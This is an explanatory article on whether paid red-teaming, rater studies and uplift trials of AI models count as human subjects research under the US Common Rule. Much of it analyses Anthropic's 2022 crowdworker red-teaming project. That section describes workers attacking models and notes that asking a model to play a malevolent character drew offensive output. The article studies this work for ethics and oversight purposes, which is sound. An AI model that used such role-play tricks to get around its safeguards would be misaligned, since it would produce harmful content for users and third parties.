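# Whether AI safety studies and red-teaming count as human subjects research

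## How US rules decide what counts as human subjects research

In US law, human subjects research is, roughly, a study that collects information about living people to learn something of general use. Federal regulations require a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) to approve many such studies before they start, and usually require researchers to get each participant's informed consent. Most other countries call the committee a research ethics committee. The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 46, subpart A. Other federal agencies have adopted it for the research they run or fund.

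Companies pay people to rate an AI model's answers or to red-team the model, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or produce harmful output. Government institutes and outside evaluators run experiments in which volunteers attempt a task with or without a model's help. Some of this work resembles a psychology experiment, and some is closer to product testing or ordinary temp work. The Common Rule has no special category for any of it, so whether a project counts as human subjects research depends on who funds it and how a few definitions, written mostly with hospitals and universities in mind, apply to it.

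The Common Rule has its origins in a medical scandal. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed the course of syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment from them. After the press exposed the study, Congress set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles for research on people. HHS issued the Common Rule on June 18, 1991, and 15 other agencies adopted the same text, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The agencies published a revision in January 2017, with the stated aims of protecting subjects better and reducing "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators" (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register, 2017). After two amendments in 2018, the revised version, known as the 2018 Requirements, applied to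 studies begun after January 21, 2019.

### The test

Five questions settle whether the rule demands anything of a project, and what:

1. Is the activity research?
2. Does it involve a human subject?
3. Does the rule bind this institution for this project?
4. Does the project fit an exemption?
5. If it does not, does it meet the criteria that an IRB must apply?

HHS's guidance on quality improvement lists the first four questions but puts exemptions before coverage. The order of those two doesn't change the result, but a private company can usually stop once it knows whether the rule binds it, so checking coverage before exemptions saves effort.

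A hypothetical firm updates its chatbot and wants to know whether the new version refuses more requests than the old one. Its engineers send both versions the same 5,000 prompts and count the refusals. Some months later, a team at the firm wants to know whether refusals in general make people trust a chatbot less. The team shows refusals to a random half of a group of users, gives the other half straight answers, and surveys everyone about trust. The two projects get very different results under the test.

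### What makes an activity research

Section 46.102 of the regulation defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation ...". The University of North Carolina's glossary entry *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* combines this with the definition of a human subject in one sentence, but a project can meet one definition without meeting the other.

In ordinary usage, a systematic investigation follows a plan for collecting and analyzing information. A red-teaming exercise with written instructions, forty recruits and a scoring scheme almost certainly qualifies, unlike an engineer's casual attempt to trick a chatbot. The definition of research mentions "testing, and evaluation", but a product test counts only if it also meets the rest of the definition.

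"Designed to" refers to the purpose of the work when it is planned. If the firm's refusal count happens to reveal a surprising fact about language models, the count does not retroactively become research. If a colleague then goes back to the stored data to establish that fact for its own sake, that is a new project and may well be research.

The definition of research is hard to apply because the rule doesn't say what "generalizable knowledge" means. The phrase is usually read to cover findings meant to hold beyond the particular product, service or group under study. On that reading, the trust experiment is research because the team wants to learn how people respond to refusals in general. The refusal count isn't, since the firm wants to know about only one update to one chatbot. Real AI work is often harder to classify. A developer may test its own model for its own purposes and also hope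 that other developers will learn from the method, and it isn't obvious how strong that hope must be for the test to count as research.

The regulation also lists activities that do not count as research, whatever their design. These include journalism, biography and oral history when they focus on the specific individuals they collect information about, according to University of Portland's *Research*, a page of definitions. The list also includes authorized operational activities in support of intelligence, defense and other national security missions. An agency that red-teams a model before using it in operations might invoke this exclusion, but it would be hard to apply to a general study of how people use AI.

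### Quality improvement, and projects that are both

Hospitals had to distinguish improvement from research long before software companies did, because they constantly measure their own work to improve it. The HHS guidance on quality improvement projects is the closest thing to an official account of how to tell the two apart. It predates the 2018 revision of the rule and cites the old paragraph numbers. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that interprets and enforces the rule, still presents the guidance as its general thinking, though not as binding law.

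On this account, most quality improvement is not research. In one example, a group of hospitals adopts a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, then checks its own records to see whether staff follow it and whether errors fall. The rule does not require IRB review for that work, or consent from patients or staff. The refusal count is comparable because the firm is checking whether its own service behaves as intended.

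But a project can be both quality improvement and research. HHS gives the example of a hospital that introduces an untested clinical intervention, partly to improve care and partly to gather scientific evidence on how well it works. The whole project may count as human subjects research, and the aim of improving care does not exempt it. The same would apply to the trust experiment if the firm also planned to use the results to tune its chatbot.

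An intent to publish does not settle whether a project is research. HHS calls it "an insufficient criterion" for deciding whether a quality improvement project involves research. People publish accounts of work that was never research because others may want to read about it, and a project can be research even when nobody intends to publish. Posting the refusal count on the firm's blog would therefore not turn it into research, and the trust experiment would still be research if the firm kept the results private.

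The hospital examples offer AI developers limited reassurance because the easy cases in the guidance mostly involve practices that already have evidence behind them. Developers spend much of their time on changes that nobody has tried before, and they often want to know why a change works as well as whether it does. Purpose still determines whether their testing is research, but these differences put more of it near the boundary than the hospital comparison suggests. HHS has not drawn an equivalent boundary for software.

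### What makes a person a human subject

A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducting research does either of two things. The investigator may obtain information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then use, study or analyze it. Or the investigator may obtain, use, study, analyze or generate "identifiable private information", with or without ever meeting the person. (The definition covers blood and tissue in the same way, which seldom matters for AI.)

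eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online text of the regulation, fills in the terms. Intervention takes in physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and also "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Changing what a chatbot tells somebody, in order to see how the person reacts, fits that description well. Interaction is broader still. It includes any "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject", so an online questionnaire is enough. Private information includes what people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay private. A medical record is the regulation's own example, and many conversations with a chatbot would seem to qualify. The information is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is.

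The words "about whom" limit who counts as a human subject. An investigator who phones a pharmacist to ask how many doses of a drug are in stock is interacting with a living person for research, perhaps systematically, but the answer is about the pharmacy. If the investigator asks how often the pharmacist makes mistakes when tired, the answer is about the pharmacist, who is now a human subject. IRBs often describe this as the difference between information about a person and information from a person. Red-teaming is hard to classify this way because a worker's attacks on a model yield data about the model and arguably about the worker too.

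The refusal count involves no human subjects, because the engineers wrote the prompts and the data describe two versions of a program. The trust experiment does involve them under any reading of the rules, because the team manipulates what users see, asks them questions, and studies their attitudes.

Research on stored data can also fall outside the definition. HHS says an analysis does not involve human subjects if the investigators cannot readily identify the people in the data and did not collect the data by interacting with them for the research. A researcher who receives chat logs with every identifying detail removed may therefore have no human subjects. Removing every such detail is difficult, however, because people type their names, employers and illnesses into chatbots.

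### Whom the rule binds

Up to this point nothing has turned on money. The next step does, and it takes most AI companies out of the rule altogether.

The Common Rule applies to human subjects research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise brings under the rule. This includes research by the agency's own employees and by universities, companies or charities working under its grants or contracts. An experiment that a company funds itself and runs on its own users is normally not covered. Coverage does not depend on risk, so a privately funded study can fall outside the rule even if it distresses its participants.

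An institution commits to following the rule through a federalwide assurance, a written promise to the government. Federal law requires one from any institution that engages in non-exempt human subjects research with HHS support, and other agencies can rely on it too. The institution gives the assurance, not its IRB, and a single assurance covers all the institution's federally supported projects and lasts five years. OHRP counted 12,533 active assurances in February 2025, according to its *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, a statement justifying changes to the paperwork.

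Until 2026, a US institution could tick a box on its Federalwide Assurance (FWA) form to extend its commitment to all its human subjects research, whoever funded it. OHRP could then investigate privately funded studies at that institution. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) listed the removal of this "check the box" option among several planned simplifications, and OHRP introduced the new form in March 2026. OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029* now limits the commitment to research that a Common Rule agency conducts or supports. An institution may still apply the same standards to all its research under its own policy, but OHRP states that it will not oversee the extra research.

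So a university's assurance does not mean that federal rules cover every study on its campus, and the same is true of companies. If the hypothetical firm won a federal grant to study chatbot addiction, it would need an assurance for that project, but the federal rules would still not cover the trust experiment, which the firm funded itself.

A private company may need or choose IRB review for other reasons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate regulations with their own definition of research, which Marshall University quotes as beginning "Any experiment that involves a test article". A test article is a product that the FDA regulates, such as a drug or a medical device, and the regulations apply regardless of who funds the research. A developer testing a chatbot as a medical device could come under them. State laws cover some private research, and a university partner may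 bring its own obligations. Companies can also volunteer for review, for instance by paying a commercial IRB. For most AI work at a private firm, though, federal rules allow the firm to run human subjects research without seeking anyone's approval.

### Exemptions

If the rule applies to a project, the project may be exempt from most of the rule's requirements. Exempt research is still human subjects research, but it falls into one of eight listed categories, mostly low-risk. Three of these categories come up often in studies of AI.

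The exemption for surveys and interviews covers research that includes only educational tests, survey or interview procedures, or observation of public behavior. The project must also meet one of three conditions: the investigator records answers so that nobody can readily identify the people who gave them; disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose those people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation; or an IRB checks, in a limited review, that the study adequately protects privacy and confidentiality. A questionnaire asking adults what they think of chatbots would normally qualify, but the exemption does not cover surveys or interviews of children.

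The trust experiment changes what users see, so it goes further than a survey and would have to use the exemption for benign behavioral interventions, which the 2018 revision introduced. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think people will find them offensive or embarrassing. Teachers College's *Common Rule Updates*, a set of training slides, gives examples such as solving puzzles under different noise conditions and playing an economic game. Participants must be adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and the data collection. The data must come from spoken or written responses or from audiovisual recording, and must meet one of the same three conditions that apply to surveys. If the researchers mislead participants about the study's purpose,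 the participants must have agreed in advance to be misled.

Ten minutes with a chatbot that sometimes refuses a harmless request could well count as benign. It is hard to argue that months with a chatbot companion are brief, or that a session in which people try to draw abuse or graphic violence out of a model is inoffensive. Online experiments face a more basic difficulty because participants must agree to the intervention in advance. If the hypothetical firm switched on refusals for half its customers and relied only on its terms of service, it would struggle to show that those customers had agreed to an intervention they had never heard of.

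The third exemption covers secondary research, the study of identifiable information that was collected for another purpose. Research can qualify if the information is publicly available. If it isn't, the research can usually still qualify if the investigator records the information in a form that does not readily identify anyone, and does not contact or re-identify the people concerned. Some health data and some government data can qualify in other ways. This exemption fits research on old chat logs or public posts, but it does not cover an experiment that a company sets up to generate new logs.

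The regulation does not specify who may declare a study exempt. OHRP has long recommended that institutions not leave the decision to the investigator, who has an interest in the answer, and many universities give it to IRB staff. The policy in the Teachers College slides is "No self-exemptions". A company outside the rule does not need an exemption, so when its paper describes a study as "exempt", it is worth finding out who decided that and under what authority.

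### What an IRB must check

Human subjects research that the rules cover and don't exempt needs an IRB's approval before it starts. The board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. If a study fits a listed category and carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination, the chair or another experienced member can review it alone.

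Under the eCFR text, researchers must keep risks as low as a sound design allows, and any remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge sought. Researchers must also choose participants fairly, protect their privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the data for signs of harm. The board must look especially hard at research on people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. This group includes "economically or educationally disadvantaged persons" and so, conceivably, some of the people who do piecework for AI companies.

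Researchers must also obtain informed consent, which means telling people what the study is for, what will happen, what the foreseeable risks are, and that they may refuse or leave without penalty. An IRB can waive consent only if the study meets certain conditions. The HHS guidance lists four: the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and participants receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The 2018 revision added another for studies that use identifiable data. If the trust experiment had federal money and the firm wanted to run it on customers without their knowledge, it would have to persuade an IRB that the study met these conditions.

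Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study among the risks of the research. A board reviewing a study of whether a chatbot helps novices with dangerous biology would weigh the risks to the novices, but the risk that the published findings might someday help a terrorist is mostly outside its responsibility. IRB approval is therefore evidence about how a study treats its participants, and rather weak evidence that the study is safe for everyone else.

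### The federal office in 2025 and 2026

The rules leave important phrases undefined, and HHS no longer has the panel of outside experts that helped interpret them for two decades. The panel, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, began work in 2003, and its recent output included advice on the use of AI in human subjects research, according to Bourque and Hesse (2025), in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*. HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025. It was one of 77 advisory boards that the department disbanded that year, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

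OHRP survives in reduced form. Its director, Molly Klote, lost the job effective July 18, 2025, after six months. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that Klote had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new staff member to study provisions of the 2018 revision. PureSource News reports that the deputy director and the head of compliance are also gone, that the policy, compliance and education divisions had no directors for about a year, and that advisers recommended a staff of at least 42 when the office opened in 2000. Its details deserve some caution because it misdates the end of the advisory committee by a year. An HHS spokesperson replied that the office "remains fully engaged and capable", and it was still operating in spring 2026, when HHS carried its newsletter announcing the new assurance form.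 Its capacity to investigate is less clear. In a June 2026 story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the former compliance head recalled that a single inquiry, into a New York psychiatric institute, had taken up about 60 to 70 percent of the division's effort.

HHS may also revise the rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision that would clarify terminology, exempt more low-risk research and make it easier to approve trivial changes to a study. The statement is part of the federal regulatory plan, which came out on July 3, 2026, according to LeadingAge's *2026 regulatory plan and unified agenda released* (2026). HHS also wants to revise the meaning of "undue influence", according to Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026). Gill, a fierce critic of the plan, was still waiting for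 a proposed text on September 20. Wider exemptions could spare some federally funded chatbot studies a full review, but none of the changes HHS has described would bring privately funded studies under the rule.

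## Anthropic's 2022 red team of paid crowdworkers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its language models. Crowdworkers take short paid jobs through online platforms. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the project in unusual detail, including the instructions and the pay. Whether the work meets the test for human subjects research depends on the part of the project, and the answer for the largest part is disputed.

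### The work

Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 from Upwork, a freelancing site. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". The instructions suggested topics but didn't require any. Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies from the model and picked the more harmful one, using their own idea of what "harmful" meant. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, and workers could do more than one task. They produced 38,961 attacks.

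The workers did not know which model they were attacking. Anthropic assigned them at random to models that differed in size and safety measures, to find out which measures worked. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, larger ones were harder to attack. The other kinds showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic also used the workers' choices between replies in the same sessions to train a separate model that scores how harmful a reply is, and then used those scores to make its chatbots safer.

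Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so Ganguli and colleagues calculated that the pay met California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour. Upwork workers got $20 an hour. In the instructions, Anthropic warned workers about upsetting content and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for it, take breaks and switch to milder jobs in between. Anthropic also told them that it would use the data for research on making AI less harmful and might publish the transcripts without names.

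Afterwards Anthropic ran a separate review task. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts, judged how well the attack had worked and tagged its subject. Reviewers had to read abuse they had no part in writing, so Anthropic took more precautions. It used only Upwork workers, paid them at least $20 an hour, let them preview and skip transcripts, and kept in touch through a shared chat channel. It also sent them an optional survey about how the work made them feel.

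Anthropic published the attacks in August 2022 with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins. It answered the question about ethical review by saying that it had used "informal, internal ethical review processes", which consisted of reading the relevant literature, consulting industry experts, trying out the work in-house and revising the interface during the project. Anthropic did not mention an IRB in its answer, or a standing committee like the one Google DeepMind has set up.

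### Running the test on each part

Anthropic appears to have paid for the project with its own money, in which case the Common Rule did not apply. A more useful question is what would have happened if a university had run the same project on a federal grant.

The project would almost certainly have counted as research. It had a plan, random assignment and a statistical analysis, and Ganguli and colleagues wanted other developers to learn from their methods. Their findings about model size also matter well beyond Anthropic's own models. A company that gathered the same attacks only to fix its next chatbot could more plausibly call the work product testing.

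It is harder to say whether the workers were human subjects, because the project collected several kinds of information. The attack transcripts are mostly about the models. Anthropic interacted with the workers, but it wanted to know how often each model misbehaved. On this view, a worker is like a pharmacist who reports how many doses are in stock.

The analysis of individual workers is less clear. About 50 people produced some 80 percent of the attacks, and some people were much better at it than others. This could have distorted the comparison between models, since a model that happened to face the best attackers would look weaker than it was. To correct for this, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model with a separate term for each worker. In simplified form:

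attack success = effect of model type and size + effect of the individual worker + effect of the platform + effect of how harmful the plan was + random error

The worker term estimates how far a person's results are above or below average after accounting for the other factors. It measures the person's skill, and the investigators obtained the data by interacting with the person and then analyzed it, which fits the literal definition of human subjects research. In the project's defense, the term was included to make the comparison of models more accurate, much as a laboratory might correct for a technician who reads a gauge slightly high. But Ganguli and colleagues also plotted the estimates for individual workers and reported as a finding that some workers are particularly effective. An IRB could reasonably decide either way on whether the workers were human subjects.

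Two surveys were plainly about the workers. In one, 115 of the 324 workers answered questions about details such as their sexual orientation, ethnicity, education and disabilities. The other, a well-being survey, asked reviewers to rate ten feelings from 0 to 4. Fifteen people gave 49 responses, which averaged 1.73 for "attentive", 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "ashamed". Anthropic published these averages as evidence about the effects of the work, although it could also describe the well-being survey as ordinary concern for its workforce. At a university, both surveys would probably have qualified for the survey exemption, because Anthropic collected the first anonymously and removed identifying details from the second.

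The well-being survey is weak evidence that the work was harmless. It covered the reviewers but not the much larger group of attackers. Ganguli and colleagues report that the attackers enjoyed the work but don't publish comparable ratings for them. The survey was also optional, went out irregularly and had no baseline from before the work. Freelancers who hope for another job also have a reason to sound cheerful, and one of them wrote, "Happy to do more of these."

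In the public release, Anthropic replaced each worker's identity with a number from 0 to 318 and used an automated filter to remove likely personal details from the text. An outsider can't readily tell who worker 112 is, so the dataset probably contains no identifiable private information as the rule defines it. But an outsider can collect everything worker 112 wrote, along with the plan behind each attack and a score for how harmful the plan was, and form a fairly detailed picture of what that worker is good at.

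### Staff or subjects?

The surveys are a small part of the project, and most of the data consists of transcripts. The best-developed argument that producing this kind of data involves no human subjects comes from Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. They accept that some crowdworkers are human subjects. In one experiment they cite, one group of workers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and another group earned a 15-cent bonus whenever a question fooled an AI model. The researchers wanted to know how the two arrangements changed what people wrote, so the workers were subjects. But in the most common kind of crowdwork, people label data that researchers will use to train a model, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that these workers are helping to carry out the research and are not its subjects.

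They start by observing that researchers sometimes label their own data and sometimes pay crowdworkers to do it. They argue that how this work is classified should depend on the work and not on who does it, so the researcher and the crowdworker are either both members of the team or both human subjects.

Both options are consistent with symmetry, so Kaushik and colleagues give further reasons. Researchers who label data are not experimenting on themselves. The information comes from them but is about something else, and it is used to build the tools for the research. Finally, they call it absurd to treat supplying information for research as enough to make someone a human subject, because every member of every research team would then be one, including a biologist who reads a measurement out to a colleague.

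The symmetry argument fits Anthropic's project well because Anthropic's own staff had also attacked the models. They found, for example, that a model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character. If those employees were not human subjects, it is hard to see why a Mechanical Turk worker trying similar tricks would be.

One could object that employees and crowdworkers are in very different positions. The employee has a salary and colleagues and knows what the experiment is for, while the crowdworker didn't know which model they were talking to. Kaushik and colleagues anticipate a similar objection and answer that a contract can change what people are entitled to without changing what kind of activity they are engaged in. That seems right, but it means that classifying the activity does little to identify who needs protection.

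The absurdity argument rules out the view that anyone who supplies information is a human subject, but not the narrower view that people become subjects when the data consist of their opinions or inventiveness. Red-teaming data are partly of that kind, since Anthropic asked workers to be creative and to decide for themselves what was harmful.

Kaushik and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies and used the results to train safer models. Kaushik and colleagues think those workers may not have been human subjects, because the information was not about them in the relevant sense. But Xu and colleagues also drew up a classification of the offensive language in the workers' messages, which somebody could use to work out which workers were inclined to use a particular kind of offensive language, or were skilled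 at it. Anthropic's subject tags and worker numbers make similar inferences possible, at least for the tagged transcripts.

Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, are much more willing to count crowdworkers as human subjects. Of the 6,776 papers they examined from three leading language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, 703 used crowdworkers. Only 14 of those, about 2 percent, mentioned IRB review or an exemption, though some of the others may have been reviewed without mentioning it. They argue that labeling, rating and writing tasks can all be research if the aim is generalizable knowledge. They also doubt that researchers can easily separate information about workers from other information. Deciding what counts as hate speech can reveal a worker's politics, and labeling emotions can reveal a mood. Even when the task is marking parts of speech, Mechanical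 Turk gives researchers the time each worker took.

Kaushik and colleagues read this as a proposal to treat all such crowdworkers as human subjects. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on language models, gives a similar summary and adds that paying people does not remove the need for ethical approval. Shmueli and colleagues' most convincing point is that the line is blurry, which is a reason to consult an IRB but does not establish what the IRB should decide. They are wrong, however, that the definition of research excludes work done in industry. Companies usually fall outside the rule because of whom it binds, not because of how it defines research.

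IRBs do not agree with one another either. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College that interviews about things, products or policies, such as students' views of the cafeteria menu, may not be human subjects research. Under Loyola University's guidance, the only questions are whether the researchers interacted with people and will publish the data. Anthropic's attackers would probably have counted as human subjects at Loyola but not at Whittier. New York University's IRB confirmed that building language datasets with crowdworkers was exempt from its oversight, even when researchers experimented with the collection methods, according to *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021). Kaushik and colleagues regard such experiments as clear cases of human subjects research.

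A federal opinion points toward wider coverage. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), an expert panel that HHS has since disbanded, considered the rule's use of the word "about." Suppose a researcher studies human faces using photographs from websites, with no interest in any particular person. The committee thought the rule was never meant to make anyone decide whether such photographs are "about" the people in them, and that requiring an answer would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. It compared the case to taking laboratory measurements from many people to establish a normal range, where the researcher has no interest in any one person's result.

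In that opinion, the committee was answering a question about identifiable private information, which is the second half of the definition of a human subject. Anthropic's workers knew that it might publish their transcripts, so the transcripts were probably not private. If the opinion did cover crowdworkers, it would defeat much of the case for treating them as staff, but it is only nonbinding advice to the secretary of HHS. The committee had also adopted its reasoning recently. In the version that HHS posted in July 2022, three months earlier, it had said that people whose identifiable private data are used in AI research should count as subjects, without discussing whether the data were about them.

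SACHRP also held that collecting data just to train or check an algorithm can count as research. It accepted the argument that such work produces no generalizable knowledge only if nobody will ever apply the algorithm beyond the original data. If developers want to use it on a wider population or on data they have not yet collected, the committee thought the work resembled developing a diagnostic test and should get the same oversight. Anthropic built its harm-scoring model to judge new conversations, so on this view the work was research whether or not anyone published it. But almost all machine learning is intended for data that nobody has collected yet, so the committee's position, taken literally, would turn a great deal of ordinary product development into research. That is hard to reconcile with HHS's relaxed attitude to hospitals that test and improve their own services.

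### Splitting a study in two

The definition also leaves a loophole, because the investigator who obtains information by interacting with people must also be the one who "uses, studies, or analyzes" it. Kaushik and colleagues point out that two teams can divide those steps. The first team pays crowdworkers to produce data, analyzes only the parts that concern a model, and publishes everything with anonymous worker numbers. It arguably has no human subjects, because it didn't study the workers. The second team downloads the data and does study the workers, but it has no human subjects either, because it never interacted with them and has no identifiable information. A single team that did both would have needed an IRB.

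This has already happened, apparently without anyone intending to avoid review. Several groups collected questions or sentences from crowdworkers and released them with anonymous worker numbers. Geva and colleagues later used such collections to show that models trained on some workers' writing did poorly on other workers' writing. They also trained models to guess which worker wrote a text. Kaushik and colleagues think the collectors and Geva's team may not have needed IRB review, although the work as a whole was partly a study of how particular people write.

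Anonymity partly protects workers from what the second team might do with the data, but not from how the first team treated them. That gap is more serious when workers are asked to write racist abuse than when they are asked to write reading-comprehension questions. Anthropic did not need the loophole, because the rule did not apply to it, and it published its own comparison of workers. But a second team could use the loophole to study Anthropic's dataset.

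Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the definition, so that it would cover an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. A team would then need an IRB's approval before collecting data that it planned to publish and that others could use to study the workers. Later users of the data would not need approval, provided they didn't try to identify anyone. In their final version, published in the magazine *ACM Queue*, Kaushik and colleagues also suggest that OHRP publish an open letter or a list of frequently asked questions to explain what "about" means.

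The extra word would not stop a single team from splitting its work. The team could get one plan past its IRB that analyzes only the models, remove the names, and then submit a second plan to study the workers, without ever releasing anything. Kaushik and colleagues therefore want IRBs to review related studies together as a portfolio. This would work only if researchers could say in advance what they will ask, but machine learning researchers often think of their questions after they have the data. Neither proposal would apply to companies that fund their own research.

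### Ordinary rater studies

Most paid work judging AI systems is much milder than red-teaming. In a typical rater study, people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and the developer uses their choices to train the model or measure how well it performs. Shmueli and colleagues found that this general kind of evaluation made up 43 percent of the crowdwork tasks in their sample, a larger share than labeling or writing.

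Suppose a university team with a federal grant asks 200 people which of two chatbots explains medical test results more clearly. If the team only reports which chatbot got more votes, the staff reading applies easily, since the researchers could have done the judging themselves. If the team also asks whether older raters prefer longer explanations, it is studying the raters, and they are human subjects. The raters and the questions on their screens may be identical in both cases. Kaushik and colleagues warn that a project's status can change when its research questions change.

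Some results could be read as being about either the research method or the people involved. Anthropic's reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A low figure could mean that the scale was vague, or that people differ about what is harmful. Anthropic wanted to know how far it could trust the ratings as a measuring instrument, but a psychologist could treat the same figure as a finding about people.

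Some IRBs would count even the simple vote as human subjects research. Shmueli and colleagues cite University of Washington guidance that asking people what they think about something usually yields information about them. The disagreement has little practical effect for a task this mild. A study in which adults agree to rate harmless text, and the researchers don't record their names, would normally fit an exemption and require only some paperwork. Red-teaming is much less likely to count as benign, so if red-teamers are human subjects, an IRB may well have to review the work rather than exempt it.

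### Whether red-teaming harms people

Evidence has accumulated since 2022 that red-teaming can be distressing. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that it carries risks beyond those of content moderation, the job of removing disturbing posts from social media. Moderators mostly look at what others have made, while red-teamers have to think like an abuser or a white supremacist and help create the material. In earlier interviews, red-teamers had described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness.

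Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character whenever she answered a question wrongly. The participants knew that she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. The effect was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. Pendse and colleagues rely mostly on comparisons with other occupations and report no new measurements of red-teamers, so their paper makes harm plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

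*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) did measure how red-teaming affected participants. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group that many Koreans look down on, and asked them to spend 45 minutes coaxing chatbots into insulting people like themselves. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply over the session, with effect sizes of about 1, where researchers usually call 0.8 large. Participants also came away thinking that others valued their group less, and five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. But their personal self-esteem and positive feelings did not change measurably, many felt empowered, and 14 wished the session had been longer.

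The study was small and had no comparison group, and its participants were attacking a stereotype that had already hurt them. It doesn't show how a typical Mechanical Turk worker felt in 2022, or how long the distress lasted. But it measured participants before and after the task, which Anthropic's survey did not. It found harm even though the researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and people trained in counseling watched the sessions.

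An IRB at KAIST, the university where most of the team worked, approved the study. Review was clearly appropriate because the researchers were studying the participants' reactions. If they had skipped the questionnaires and interviews and kept only the chatbots' replies, the participants would have gone through the same 45 minutes but, under the staff reading, might not have been human subjects. The definition depends on what investigators learn about people, so a team that never asks its red-teamers how they feel is less likely to need review than one that does.

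### Automation and labor law

Having AI systems do the attacking can spare people this work. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 190 of them automated and 38 manual. When one model attacks another, there is no human subject, for the same reason that there is none when an engineer counts refusals. The published literature may exaggerate the shift to automation, though, because a new algorithm is easier to publish than another round of paid labor. People still decide what the automated attackers look for. Feffer and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions strongly affected the results, and one of the templates they adapted for their AI attackers was written by Anthropic for its crowdworkers.

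Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, doubt that automation will ever remove people entirely, because judgments about harm are contentious and keep changing. They worry that it will instead make the remaining workers easier to overlook and draw money away from their care. Their prediction may prove too confident, since models now do much of the attacking, but people still have to check whether the models' standard of harm matches a human one.

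Kaushik and colleagues think that labor law protects the people who remain better than research ethics does. They accept that crowdworkers face risks, but argue that most jobs carry risks, and that societies deal with these through rules on employment and workplace safety, without calling every employee a research subject. Pendse and colleagues also treat the mental health of red-teamers as a matter of workplace safety. There are good reasons for this view. Labor law can deal with pay and with harm that builds up over months, whereas an IRB normally looks at one study at a time. Labor law also binds private companies, whoever funds the work.

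The proposal's weakness is that crowdworkers are among the people labor law protects least. *Ethics Whitepaper* describes crowdwork as insecure and often very badly paid, without basic workplace rights or any means of redress against a bad employer. Gillespie and colleagues add that protections become harder to assert once companies outsource the work, often overseas. They are also wary of employers monitoring workers' moods, because this can become surveillance and a company may not want to learn something that exposes it to a lawsuit.

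The research ethics rule that participants may stop at any time without penalty would have helped in 2022. Kim and colleagues promised their participants full payment even if they left early. The content-safety professionals Anthropic consulted had similarly recommended paying for time instead of output. Anthropic paid the Upwork reviewers this way. But on Mechanical Turk, where it found most of its attackers, it paid by the completed set, so a worker who wanted to stop after three conversations stood to lose the fee.

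## The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices

People can disagree over whether the workers on Anthropic's red team were human subjects because the team produced data mostly about models. There is much less room for disagreement about participants in an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without one. Developers use these studies to judge whether a model could help an amateur do something dangerous. Researchers often give one group AI tools and limit a control group to basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models.

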